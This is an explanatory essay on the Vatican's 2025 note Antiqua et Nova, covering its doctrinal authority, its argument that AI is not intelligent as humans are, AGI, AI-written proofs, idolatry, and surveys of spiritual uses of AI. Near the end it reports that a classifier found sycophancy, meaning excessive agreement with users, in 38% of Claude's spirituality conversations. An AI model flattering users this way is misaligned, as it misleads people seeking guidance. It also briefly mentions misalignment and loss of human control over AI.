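# Antiqua et Nova: the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence

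## What is Antiqua et Nova, and what authority does it have?

*Antiqua et Nova* is a Catholic Church document on artificial intelligence (AI), subtitled "Note on the Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence". The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which oversees Catholic teaching, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education issued it on 28 January 2025. Dicasteries are departments of the Holy See's central administration. In 117 numbered paragraphs, the note compares human intelligence with the abilities of machines, draws from the comparison a test for judging uses of AI, and applies the test to fields ranging from schooling to war.

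Pope Francis approved the text and ordered its publication on 14 January 2025, at an audience with the four officials who signed it. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, prefect, or head, of the doctrinal dicastery, signed with Monsignor Armando Matteo, secretary of its doctrinal section. Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, prefect of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, signed with Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of its culture section. The note was issued on 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose account of the intellect is central to it.

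The title is Latin for "old and new" and comes from the opening words, "With wisdom both ancient and new". They allude to Matthew 13:52, where Jesus compares a scribe trained for the kingdom of heaven to a householder who brings out of his store things new and old. The Vienna social ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a commentary also titled *Antiqua et nova* (2025), notes that Matthew puts the new first and the dicasteries reversed the order. He takes this as a clue to their method of starting from the tradition and looking at new conditions through it. The note's structure supports this reading, since 23 paragraphs on the philosophical and theological tradition come before any ethical guidance.

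The dicasteries address the note to "those entrusted with transmitting the faith", meaning parents, teachers, pastors and bishops (par. 5). They also want a broader public to be able to follow it, particularly people who agree that technology should serve the human person and the common good. Engineers and legislators are therefore not the primary audience, although much of the later guidance concerns their work.

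### How far the note binds Catholics

Bishop David O'Connell of Trenton writes in *Mary, Mother of the Faithful People of God* (2025) that a doctrinal note is an official teaching document in which the doctrinal dicastery clarifies and safeguards Catholic teaching on a particular question. It is not legislation. *Antiqua et Nova* fits this definition a little loosely. A commentator observes in *AI and the Vatican* that the dicastery has usually written notes to correct errors or reaffirm truths under challenge, whereas this one mainly explains to believers and non-believers what AI is and how people can use it well.

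The authority of *Antiqua et Nova* follows from a rule in *Donum Veritatis*, a 1990 instruction on the work of theologians from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, as the Vatican's doctrinal office was then called. According to par. 18, documents of that office which the pope expressly approves "participate in the ordinary magisterium of the successor of Peter". The magisterium is the Church's teaching authority, and the ordinary magisterium is its everyday exercise, as opposed to the rare solemn definitions that Catholics hold to be infallible. *Antiqua et Nova* meets the condition because it closes with a record of Francis's approval and his name.

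The canon lawyer David P. Long, in *What Binds Us* (2025), distinguishes three levels of Church teaching by the response Catholics owe to each. They owe faith to truths that God has revealed, such as the Trinity, and whoever denies these leaves the communion of the Church. They owe firm assent to truths with a necessary connection to revelation, and Long's examples include the teaching on euthanasia. They owe "religious submission of intellect and will" to everything the Church teaches with authority but not definitively. Long explains this as a real, inner compliance, in proportion to the nature of the teaching, its roots in earlier doctrine, and how and how often the Church proposes it. The note defines no doctrine, so it belongs at the third level. Catholics may not dismiss it as one opinion among others, but disagreeing with it is not heresy.

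The statements in the note also differ in authority. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith acknowledged in par. 24 of its instruction that when Church authorities address open questions, they sometimes mix solid principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", and that often only time separates the two. Long similarly distinguishes doctrine from prudential judgements, which include social and scientific assessments. He writes that these judgements deserve respectful consideration but should not be treated as irreformable. *Antiqua et Nova* contains both kinds of statement. The dicasteries repeat long-standing doctrine when they teach that a person's worth rests on creation in God's image and not on ability (par. 34). Their statement that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (par. 32) is an assessment of the state of a technology, as the word "currently" indicates.

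Two details place the note fairly low within the ordinary magisterium. The first is the form of approval. As Long explains, a pope can make a department's document his own act by approving it *in forma specifica* ("in specific form"). The closing formula of *Antiqua et Nova* lacks that phrase, so the note remains a text of the two dicasteries, with papal approval.

The subtitle also calls the document a "Note", not a "Doctrinal Note". In November 2025 Cardinal Fernández presented *Mater Populi Fidelis*, a text on the Virgin Mary that is called a "Doctrinal Note". Scrosati, in *Per far sparire la Corredentrice non basta dire "magistero"* (2025), quotes him as saying that the word "doctrinal" gave that note a special value, above the other documents his office had published in the previous two years. Fernández did not mention *Antiqua et Nova*, but it was published within those two years. The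 Catholic Herald (2026) described even the Marian note as an act of the ordinary magisterium "at a lower level".

### What the dicasteries drew on

Much of the note's material on AI itself comes from Francis, who had spoken on the subject since at least 2019. The dicasteries rely most on four of his texts, each for a different purpose.

In March 2023 Francis addressed the Minerva Dialogues, a meeting that the culture dicastery sponsors. Antiqua et Nova draws on this address for the statement that the intrinsic dignity of every man and woman must be "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies" (par. 42) and for the observation that digital technologies have so far increased inequality (par. 52). Its hopeful passage on agriculture, education and culture (par. 51) and its warning that AI at work could enrich a few and impoverish many (par. 68) come from his message for the World Day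 of Peace on 1 January 2024. Three weeks later, in his message for the World Day of Social Communications, he called for a "wisdom of the heart", a phrase that recurs from the note's introduction to its closing pages, and remarked that the word "intelligence" can mislead when applied to machines (par. 35).

The fourth text is his speech of 14 June 2024 to the G7 summit in southern Italy. In it he contrasted the machine, which makes a technical choice among possibilities, with human beings, who "in their hearts are capable of deciding" (par. 46). He also argued that a technology always reflects something of its inventors' worldview (n. 86), an idea the dicasteries built into their ethical test.

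According to Long, a pope's less formal remarks do not normally impose any doctrinal obligation, though repeating the same teaching across formal settings can signal that he means to teach with authority. The note's most important effect on Francis's statements on AI was probably to give their content a settled doctrinal rank, which a speech to heads of government lacks. The content gained that rank when the dicasteries worked it into a document that he approved.

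The dicasteries could also draw on *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a scholarly book by the AI research group of the culture dicastery's own Centre for Digital Culture, edited by Matthew Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld, Paul Scherz and Jordan Wales. They recommend its pages on the human person in n. 14 and its pages on ethics in n. 98. Like the book, the note treats anthropology before ethics, which suggests that the book influenced its structure, although both footnotes offer it only as further reading.

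### The six parts

Part I (pars. 1–6) presents technology as part of human collaboration with God in perfecting creation. It treats AI separately from other inventions because AI's makers aim to imitate the human intelligence that designed it, and because AI can arrive at solutions its programmers did not foresee (par. 3).

Part II (pars. 7–12) covers the history of AI from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, to present-day machine learning. It introduces artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system able to do any cognitive task that humans can do, and superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. The dicasteries present both as aspirations of some researchers (par. 9), and object that people in the field define intelligence by its outputs alone. Part III (pars. 13–35) sets out the richer account of human intelligence that they prefer.

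Part IV (pars. 36–48) covers ethics and responsibility. In par. 45 the dicasteries worry that people may have less control over AI systems as the systems learn more independently. AI safety researchers discuss a related problem called misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended.

Part V (pars. 49–107) makes up half the document and applies the argument under ten headings, from society and human relationships to warfare and the relationship with God. The section on warfare discusses autonomous weapons and then existential risk. In the research literature, that term means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The dicasteries use it more loosely, for threats to "entire regions" as well as to all of humanity (par. 101).

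Part VI (pars. 108–117) is the most meditative. The dicasteries agree with the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev that it is unworthy of human beings to shift responsibility onto machines (par. 111). They also share the French novelist Georges Bernanos's view that the danger lies less in the number of machines than in the number of people who have learned from childhood to want only what machines can give (par. 112).

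### The ethical test

The dicasteries deny that technology is neutral (par. 36). Their test for an application of AI therefore covers its ends, its means and the "overall vision" it incorporates, which is the picture of the human person that its makers have built into it, openly or not (pars. 41–42). All three must respect human dignity and promote the common good. Dignity is the worth that every person has regardless of ability (par. 34). The common good is the sum of the social conditions that allow people, as groups or as individuals, to reach their fulfilment (par. 55).

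An application has to pass on every count, so a good purpose cannot justify a bad method. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to decide who receives treatment, with the legitimate aim of making scarce resources go further. But if the system ranks patients mainly by cost or efficiency, its method penalises the frailest and reflects a view of patients as expenses. The dicasteries reject this use outright (par. 75) and class it under the "technocratic paradigm", Francis's name for the view that technology can solve every problem and efficiency comes first.

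The criterion applies to developers, owners, operators, regulators and users (par. 43). The dicasteries ask people to use it to judge individual applications in particular contexts, and expect them to revise their responses as the effects become clearer (par. 110). They leave this work to every level of society in accordance with subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should support lower ones and not take over what the lower ones can do themselves.

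Little of this depends on Catholic belief. *AI and the Vatican* finds several of the note's principles strikingly similar to the recommendations on AI ethics that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, published in 2021. That helps with the wider audience mentioned in par. 5, but it also means the test shares a weakness with many such documents: it names what to examine but gives little guidance on how to turn the answers into rules or designs. Filipović, who otherwise commends the note, regrets that it lacks a political perspective and passes over the debate on global regulation. The complaint is fair, because the dicasteries ask for regulatory frameworks that keep all legal entities accountable (par. 46) but do not describe any.

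Part V is more concrete. The table gives one use of AI that the dicasteries accept and one that they reject in each of seven fields. Their language varies in strength. They call passing AI off as a person for fraudulent purposes "a grave ethical violation" and exploitative surveillance "unjustifiable", while on the environment they criticise an attitude more than a particular use.

| Field | Accepted use | Rejected use | Paragraphs |
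|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Helping people form genuine connections with one another | Passing AI off as a person | 62–63 |
| Work | Freeing workers for more innovative tasks | Reducing workers to "cogs in a machine" | 66, 70 |
| Healthcare | Assisting with diagnosis | Delegating decisions about treatment to AI | 72, 74 |
| Education | Tailored support and quick feedback, alongside a teacher | Misrepresenting the use of AI | 80, 84 |
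| Deepfakes and misinformation | Directing people to sound sources | Making false images, video or audio to deceive or harm | 85, 87 |
| Surveillance | Monitoring within proper authority and under public oversight | Monitoring to exploit people or restrict their freedom | 93 |
| Environment | Forecasting extreme climate events | Trusting new technology alone to solve ecological problems | 95, 97 |

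### The note after Francis

Francis died in April 2025, three months after the note appeared. The note still stands, because *Donum Veritatis* ties such documents to the papal office rather than to the individual pope. His successor, Leo XIV, has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, a more authoritative kind of document. Leo signed the encyclical, "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Holy See published it ten days later.

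Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical of 1891. Catholics usually date their Church's social teaching, its doctrine on economic and political life, from *Rerum Novarum*. The National Catholic Register, in *Full Text of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026), places the new encyclical in that tradition.

An encyclical is a teaching letter that a pope issues in his own name. Long says that popes often reserve encyclicals for more important topics, and advises readers to treat any encyclical as serious papal teaching. An encyclical generally belongs to the same ordinary magisterium as the note, so it calls for the same kind of response, and it is not automatically infallible. Leo's encyclical carries more weight than the note because he teaches in his own person, whereas Francis approved a text that two of his departments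 had written. Long also counts continuity with earlier teaching as a sign of greater authority. Any point that Leo repeats from *Antiqua et Nova* therefore binds Catholics more strongly than it did in January 2025, while a point he leaves out keeps only the rank it had in the note.

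## Why does the note say AI is not intelligent as humans are, and what follows for AGI?

The ethical test in *Antiqua et Nova* asks what picture of the human person a technology carries. The dicasteries set out their own picture by asking whether "intelligence" means the same thing in machines and in people. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI researchers call a system intelligent because of what it can do, however it does it (pars. 10–11).
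2. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, lives in relationships and seeks truth and ultimately God (pars. 13–29).
3. An AI system has no body, no personal history and no conscience (pars. 31–33, 39).
4. Therefore "intelligence" has two meanings, and AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (par. 35).

This conclusion is about what a word means, and n. 70 still allows "artificial intelligence" as a technical term. *Antiqua et Nova* makes a stronger claim in par. 12, that AI cannot think.

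### The steps of the argument

The dicasteries' main example of the functional view is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. The dicasteries object that "behaviour" covers only certain intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity and moral and religious sensibility (par. 11). In the National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn't Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (2026), the philosopher Joshua Hochschild interprets the test as a working rule that let engineers avoid the question of what intelligence is. On that reading, the objection applies best to people who later turned the rule into a definition.

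*Antiqua et Nova* starts its own account of intelligence from Aquinas, who distinguished two modes of one human intelligence. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth (par. 14). Someone working through a proof line by line uses *ratio*, but reasoning needs starting points, such as that a whole is greater than its part, and a person grasps these by *intellectus*. In the note's wider account, a person's intelligence also shapes willing, loving and choosing (par. 15), normally works through the body (par. 17) and develops with and through other people (par. 18). Its examples of intelligence include an artisan discerning a form in raw material and a friend knowing the right word to say (par. 27).

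Antiqua et Nova argues that AI systems lack the lived experience through which human intelligence develops. A child learns through sensation, emotion and contact with other people, while a machine-learning system adjusts to large sets of data, some of which record human experiences (par. 31). A machine also has no conscience and bears no responsibility for its decisions, so only the human being is a moral agent (par. 39).

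AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious perspectives to AI ethics, has published a commentary arguing that the comparison is uneven because it sets an ideal of human intelligence beside a functional description of AI. Many people have a poor relationship with the truth, and not all of them care for the world. The dicasteries answer in par. 15 that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature whether a person exercises it well or badly. They are comparing what humans and machines are, so the average person's performance would not settle the question.

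Filipović doubts that human intelligence ever works without technology. He argues that people approach the true and the good only with tools of knowledge, so relationships with machines may be part of how they come to understand reality. He concedes that the objection is not very damaging, since the dicasteries are not hostile to technology. It does, however, weaken any suggestion that people first encounter reality without tools and then add machines.

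The dicasteries also have a moral reason for keeping the two meanings apart. People who treat human and machine intelligence as nearly equivalent may come to value one another by the work they can do (par. 34). That would endanger people who cannot work, such as an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering.

Antiqua et Nova calls the habit of valuing people by the work they can do "functionalist" (par. 34), but it uses the same word for a theory of mind in par. 10. A philosopher can hold that minds are functional systems and still believe that every human being has equal worth. Par. 34 therefore gives a reason to be careful with language, but no evidence about what machines are. Its moral teaching would also survive if the argument about AI failed, because human worth doesn't depend on ability and so can't be taken away by a more able machine.

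### Present limits and limits in principle

Some statements in Antiqua et Nova, like the one about moral discernment in par. 32, describe the technology of January 2025. The note also contrasts human intelligence with "current AI systems" (par. 30) and describes how "most contemporary" systems work (par. 8). New systems could make any of these statements out of date without affecting Catholic doctrine.

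Other statements are not limited to current AI. *Antiqua et Nova* says that a logical-mathematical framework imposes "inherent limitations" on AI (par. 31), and that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy (par. 61). It accepts talk of machines "thinking" only in the sense of calculation, and adds that human thought by its nature "eludes programming" (n. 12).

In its decisive passage (n. 10), *Antiqua et Nova* says that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". Even the best possible performance would not change this conclusion. The note's distinction between human and artificial intelligence therefore does not depend on a list of tasks that machines fail.

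Defenders of the note sometimes support its distinction between human and artificial intelligence by pointing to the limits of current systems. The National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After 'Antiqua et Nova'* (2026), for example, relies partly on a psychiatrist's observation that these systems cannot continually build new learning into old. The argument in n. 10 does not depend on that limitation, so removing it would not affect the argument.

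But the four steps do not quite establish n. 10. They show that a machine's intelligence would not be human intelligence, while leaving open whether a machine could have some other kind of understanding. The Catholic tradition itself recognises intelligences without bodies, so lacking a body cannot be enough to rule out understanding in AI. According to par. 25, human intelligence reflects God's, and n. 34 quotes an ancient Christian writer who compares human thoughts with those of angels.

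The note's argument has to depend on two other ideas. One is that the human intellect belongs to a soul that transcends the material world (par. 17). The other is that fully grasping meaning requires "a personal subjectivity" (n. 40), that is, someone who does the understanding. The note states both ideas without arguing for either at length.

### What the note holds about AGI

*Antiqua et Nova* does not say that AGI is impossible. It calls AGI hypothetical (pars. 9, 104), rejects some of the hopes people attach to it, and denies that AI thinks. It gives no date or probability for AGI's arrival.

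Antiqua et Nova defines AGI in a way that leaves open whether it could be built. Par. 9 defines it by the tasks it could perform, and the argument that performance is not the same as understanding cannot rule out any level of performance. Par. 104 describes AGI a little differently, as a form of AI that would "match or surpass human intelligence". The functional sense of intelligence fits better there, because the passage reports the hopes of scientists and futurists. In the full sense of Part III, which includes embodied and spiritual life, no machine could match human intelligence.

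*Antiqua et Nova* objects most firmly to the philosophies associated with AGI. In n. 9 it describes transhumanists, who expect technology to free people from their biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect it to change human identity until humanity is no longer truly human. According to the note, both groups treat the body as an obstacle, whereas the Church teaches that the person is a unity of body and soul and that the body shares in human dignity. This objection is a judgement about what would be good for people, so it would apply equally if AGI were achieved.

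Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University, writing in Commonweal (2025), reads the note as more of a forecast. He thinks the dicasteries aim to temper both hopes and fears about human-level AGI "in any foreseeable future", and that they cast convincing doubt on its prospects. His reading is right only if "human-level" means having a human kind of mind. Banchoff also allows that the gap might close if scientists one day reduced consciousness and free will to material causes and replicated them in machines. The dicasteries do not allow for this, since on their account the soul transcends matter. The reduction therefore could not succeed, and an apparent success would fall under n. 10.

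### A hard case: the proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Recent mathematics offers a test of these statements. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a stuck researcher but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) described two AI-written proofs of a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had released them on the same day.

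The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a table with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. Their definitions are almost as similar for larger tables, but the determinant is easy to compute and the permanent seems hard. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Proving VP ≠ VNP means showing that the number of operations needed for the permanent of an *n* × *n* table grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

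Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant *c*. A fixed power *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), and *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds *k* log *n* for any *k*, so *n*^*k* operations are not enough for any fixed *k*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson describes both proofs as a highly nontrivial "compression" followed by diagonalisation, a classic technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

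*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude discovered the result and wrote the 70-page paper, and that researchers helped improve the presentation. The model also produced a version of about 73,000 lines in Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof.

Several of the dicasteries' sentences now look strained:

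- **Par. 8** contrasts statistical inference with logical deduction. The contrast may still describe how a model produces text, but these models produced deductions that a checker accepts. Nor does "narrow" suit a system that can find a proof, explain it and formalise it.
- **Par. 30** describes AI as imitating certain outputs of human intelligence. Claude learned from human mathematics, but no human being had produced a proof of this theorem for it to imitate.
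- **Par. 33** mentions "surprising insights" in describing what sets human intelligence apart. The compression step would count as one if a mathematician had found it.
- **N. 12** limits machine thinking to calculation. A search for a proof that occupied specialists for decades fits that word only if "calculation" covers most of what mathematicians do. And nobody programmed the solution, so "eludes programming" no longer marks off human thought.

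Antiqua et Nova qualifies its claims about AI. Paragraph 8 describes what is typical of AI systems and acknowledges that they can produce solutions their programmers did not anticipate. The contrasts it draws between AI and human intelligence are more open to challenge than any firm prediction.

The proofs do not contradict other sentences in the note. Par. 31 says that AI is confined to a "logical-mathematical framework", and proving a theorem does not show that AI can work outside it. The proofs have no bearing on moral discernment or authentic relationships (par. 32), or on what a person learns from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset (par. 33). They do not refute n. 10 either. The proof checker Lean verifies thousands of steps without error, and few people suppose that it understands them. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, but the dicasteries can classify that as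 performance too.

If no AI performance could be evidence against n. 10, then n. 10 gives no information about what an AGI could do. Readers would be wrong to take it as reassurance that machines will stay behind human experts.

### Objections and a Thomist defence

Functionalists reject the distinction. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) states their position in its simplest form, that a system is intelligent if its inputs and outputs match a human being's, however it works inside. The paper replies that two systems can behave alike even though one coordinates reasons and the other only parrots. This reply works against the claim that a machine that looks up stored answers is intelligent, but it is less effective against functionalists who care about inner organisation as well as outward behaviour.

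*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the functionalist mind as intricate machinery in which every mental state has a role. On that view, how a system generates its responses matters a great deal, so the note's complaint in par. 11 does not apply. The note's definition of functionalism in n. 10 is also too narrow, because it assumes that physics or mathematics can entirely quantify the mind's functions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that functionalism does not necessarily imply that the mind is a computation.

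A functionalist can object that if human minds are themselves functional, saying an AGI would "remain functional" does not show that it falls short of human intelligence. The dicasteries can answer only by defending the claim that human minds are more than functional, which they base on the soul.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reaches the same point by a different argument in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* (2026). He objects to the inference that a system made of very simple parts cannot be intelligent, which he finds in phrases such as "just predicting the next word". He replies that the human brain consists of particles mindlessly bumping into each other, yet intelligence emerges from it. Häggström aims this reply mainly at secular critics of AI, and says only that a sentence in Leo XIV's encyclical hints at the same inference. The reply applies equally to any reader who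 thinks the phrase "statistical inference" in par. 8 is enough to show that AI is not intelligent.

Häggström concedes that the pope can give a reply that the secular critics can't. Someone who believes that God gives each person an immortal soul can deny that the brain is a counterexample, since on this view a human being is more than particles. Häggström thinks the belief is mistaken but the worldview is coherent. His concession helps the note's case, but an argument that depends on belief in a soul is harder to offer to the wider public that the dicasteries hoped to reach.

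Thomists, the philosophical followers of Aquinas, think reason alone can support the missing premise. Hochschild sketches their case, which he traces back to Plato and Aristotle. They argue that the mind can form universal concepts, which go beyond any physical instance. For example, the concept of a triangle covers all triangles, while every drawing of one has a particular size and shape. Thomists conclude that the power to grasp such concepts cannot be wholly material, so a wholly material machine does not have it.

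A critic can answer that a physical thing may stand for a universal without being one, as the printed word "triangle" does. The Thomist will reply that the word has meaning only because people give it one. They then disagree about whether anything in a machine can have meaning for the machine itself, which a correct proof does not settle.

Pakaluk (2026) argues in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, that AI understands nothing and only predicts the speech of those who do. The AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP make this harder to maintain as a full description, because the models used mathematicians' language and some of their oldest methods to reach a result that no mathematician had reached.

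The American philosopher Edward Feser (2026) offers a definition that is easier to test AI against. He defines intelligence as the connected set of capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He says mathematics flows from intelligence, but he denies that new mathematics by a machine would show that the machine is intelligent. In the Catholic World Report article *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he compares people who define intelligence by performance to a miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" and so cannot tell it from pyrite.

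The analogy is only partly fair, because a chemist can test a yellow metal in other ways, while Thomists have not yet agreed on a test for whether a machine has concepts. Until they do, their defence depends on the metaphysical argument about universals.

Even if the Thomist argument succeeds completely, it does not limit what AI can do. A system can outwit or harm people without understanding anything in the Thomist sense, just as a chess program can win without knowing what a game is. The dicasteries accept that AI can have this kind of power. They write that AI can already supersede human abilities in many fields (par. 9), and that people may lose some control over systems as those systems learn more independently (par. 45). Häggström suspects that people who deny that AI is really intelligent come to assume that it can never challenge humanity, but the four steps do not support that assumption.

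### The distinction in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV repeated the distinction in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which carries more weight than the note. In par. 99 he warns against equating AI's "intelligence" with that of human beings. He writes that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence and often surpass it in speed, but have no body, experiences or moral conscience and "do not understand what they produce". *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI "cannot currently replicate" moral discernment, while Leo writes, without the qualifier "currently", that such systems do not judge good and evil.

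In par. 98, however, he is more cautious than the dicasteries were. He warns that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated, and that even designers have a limited understanding of how their systems work, because they "cultivate" them more than they build them. He adds that the systems' internal representations and computations remain largely unknown. Häggström sees some tension between the two paragraphs, though perhaps not a full contradiction. It is fair to ask how anyone can know that these systems do not understand if nobody knows what goes on inside them.

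The answer depends on why Leo denies that AI understands. If his reason is that only a being with a spiritual soul can understand, he does not need to know what happens inside the machine. But he also describes machine learning as "a form of statistical adaptation", a claim about how it works that research could complicate. Hochschild observes that Leo offers no arguments for his denial, although Catholic theology and philosophy could have supplied several.

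Some of that research came up when the Vatican presented the encyclical on 25 May. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that his team, which studies the internal structure of AI models, keeps finding evidence of introspection and states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, but that he did not know what this meant. A functionalist would treat such states as at least initial evidence of a mind, while under n. 10 they would count only as more function, however closely they resembled human ones.

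## What does the note warn about idolatry and concentrated power?

People can treat an AI system as if it understands things, whether or not it does. In pars. 104–107 the dicasteries warn that some may go further and put AI in the place of God. They warn about the companies that control AI mainly in pars. 53–54 and 64. The two warnings are connected in practice, because a company has an unusual kind of influence over people who consult its system about the meaning of life.

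### From longing to self-worship

*Antiqua et Nova* says that as society loses its connection with the transcendent, some people look to AI for meaning or fulfilment (par. 104). The dicasteries hold that only communion with God can satisfy this longing, and cite the opening of Augustine's *Confessions*, where he tells God that the human heart is restless until it rests in him. They call it idolatry to put something humans have made in God's place (par. 105), and cite passages from Exodus that include the commandment against carved images and the story of the golden calf, which the Israelites made while Moses was away on Mount Sinai.

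Antiqua et Nova contrasts AI with the idols that Psalm 115 mocks for having mouths but not speaking. AI can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so". The note cites Revelation 13:15, in which the image of a beast receives breath, speaks and has those who refuse to worship it killed. The verse provides a biblical precedent for a talking idol, but the note does not suggest that AI fulfils a prophecy.

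When an AI system answers them, people may begin to see it as an "Other" greater than themselves, with which they can share their existence and responsibilities. But people designed it, trained it on human material and keep it running by their labour. The dicasteries infer that people who worship AI are worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work". In n. 195, they explain this enslavement by quoting John Paul II, who wrote in 1987 that the resources at humanity's disposal easily turn against it unless a moral understanding guides their use.

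The inference from worshipping AI to worshipping humanity is the weakest part of this argument. The phrase "a pale reflection of humanity" fits a system that recombines what people have written better than it fits one that proves new theorems. Someone might also revere AI because its abilities seem inhuman. Par. 106 contains a stronger argument from the Book of Wisdom, that the man who makes an idol is mortal but still better than the idol, because he has life and it never had any. This ranking depends on life rather than ability, so a more capable machine would not overturn it, although a reader who thinks machines might be conscious would still dispute it.

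### Tools, comfort and salvation

In the note, idolatry means substituting a made thing for God, so relying on a tool is not in itself idolatry. The dicasteries worry about people who depend too much on AI for their decisions (par. 46), but a doctor who accepts every diagnosis a program offers is careless rather than idolatrous. Asking a chatbot where to read about a Bible passage is not idolatry either, since the dicasteries approve of AI that directs people to sound sources (par. 85).

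It is harder to tell whether taking comfort from a chatbot is idolatry. Par. 63 doesn't use that word, but it warns that people who replace relationships with God and others with technology risk putting "a lifeless image" in their place. It cites Psalm 106:20 and Romans 1:22–23, which condemn people who exchanged the glory of God for an image. The dicasteries' warning applies to someone who gives up prayer because the chatbot replies, but not to a lonely person who talks to a chatbot at night and to friends by day.

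The same program might help one believer find words for a prayer and, for another, take the place of God. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used imagined AI systems to prompt Korean Christians to reflect on what they value in prayer.

Expecting AGI to save humanity is idolatrous if it means expecting AGI to give life meaning, because according to Antiqua et Nova only God can do that. Hoping that AGI will cure diseases is not idolatrous, and the note expresses gratitude that technology has remedied "countless evils" (par. 38). A person who wants AGI to settle how people should live, so that nobody has to decide, comes close to idolatry by handing over responsibilities that belong to human beings alone (par. 111). The note mentions the hope of a vastly longer life (par. 9) but does not say whether it is idolatrous.

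### Evidence on spiritual uses of AI

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) draws on online surveys of 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. Barna, an American firm that studies religion, produced the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Among practising Christians, 48% said they would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, and 54% said the same about having a sense of meaning or purpose. The figures for pastors were 12% and 6%. Among all adults surveyed, 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as a pastor's. But 65% of practising Christians were concerned about AI starting to act as a replacement for God.

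People act on this trust less often than they express it. Barna found that only about a third of practising Christians had used AI for spiritual guidance or questions about the Bible in the past month, and that these uses ranked well below everyday tasks.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025) found a similar result for adults as a whole. Of the roughly 5,000 Americans who answered its questions about AI in June 2025, 73% thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, the Church Times reported. The other 27% did not rule out such a role, which is close to the 30% of Barna's adults who put AI's spiritual advice on a level with a pastor's.

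Neither survey measured worship. A person who trusts AI as much as a pastor is treating it like a fallible human adviser, not like God. Mass worship also looks unlikely for now. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans remain deeply sceptical of AI, although about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily.

The surveys fit badly with the explanation in par. 104 that people turn to AI because they have lost touch with God. Practising Christians expressed more trust in AI than non-practising ones in nearly every area of life, so this cannot be the main reason. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since Barna found that 44% of practising Christians often use AI in their personal lives, compared with 29% of non-practising ones. The warning still holds, because in the dicasteries' own example, the Israelites who made the golden calf were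 believers whom God had just led out of Egypt.

Records of conversations suggest that people seldom ask AI for spiritual guidance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 38,000 of these sought personal guidance, and 76% of those concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Spirituality was one of five smaller topics, so it made up at most about 1.4% of the 639,000 conversations.

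An automatic classifier found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in 38% of the conversations about spirituality, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Claude's users do not represent the public, and the classifier, itself a Claude model, may have mistaken some ordinary respect for a user's beliefs for flattery. Still, the figure makes the dicasteries' claim about self-worship more concrete, because a person who asks a machine for higher guidance and gets their own opinion back is deferring to themselves.

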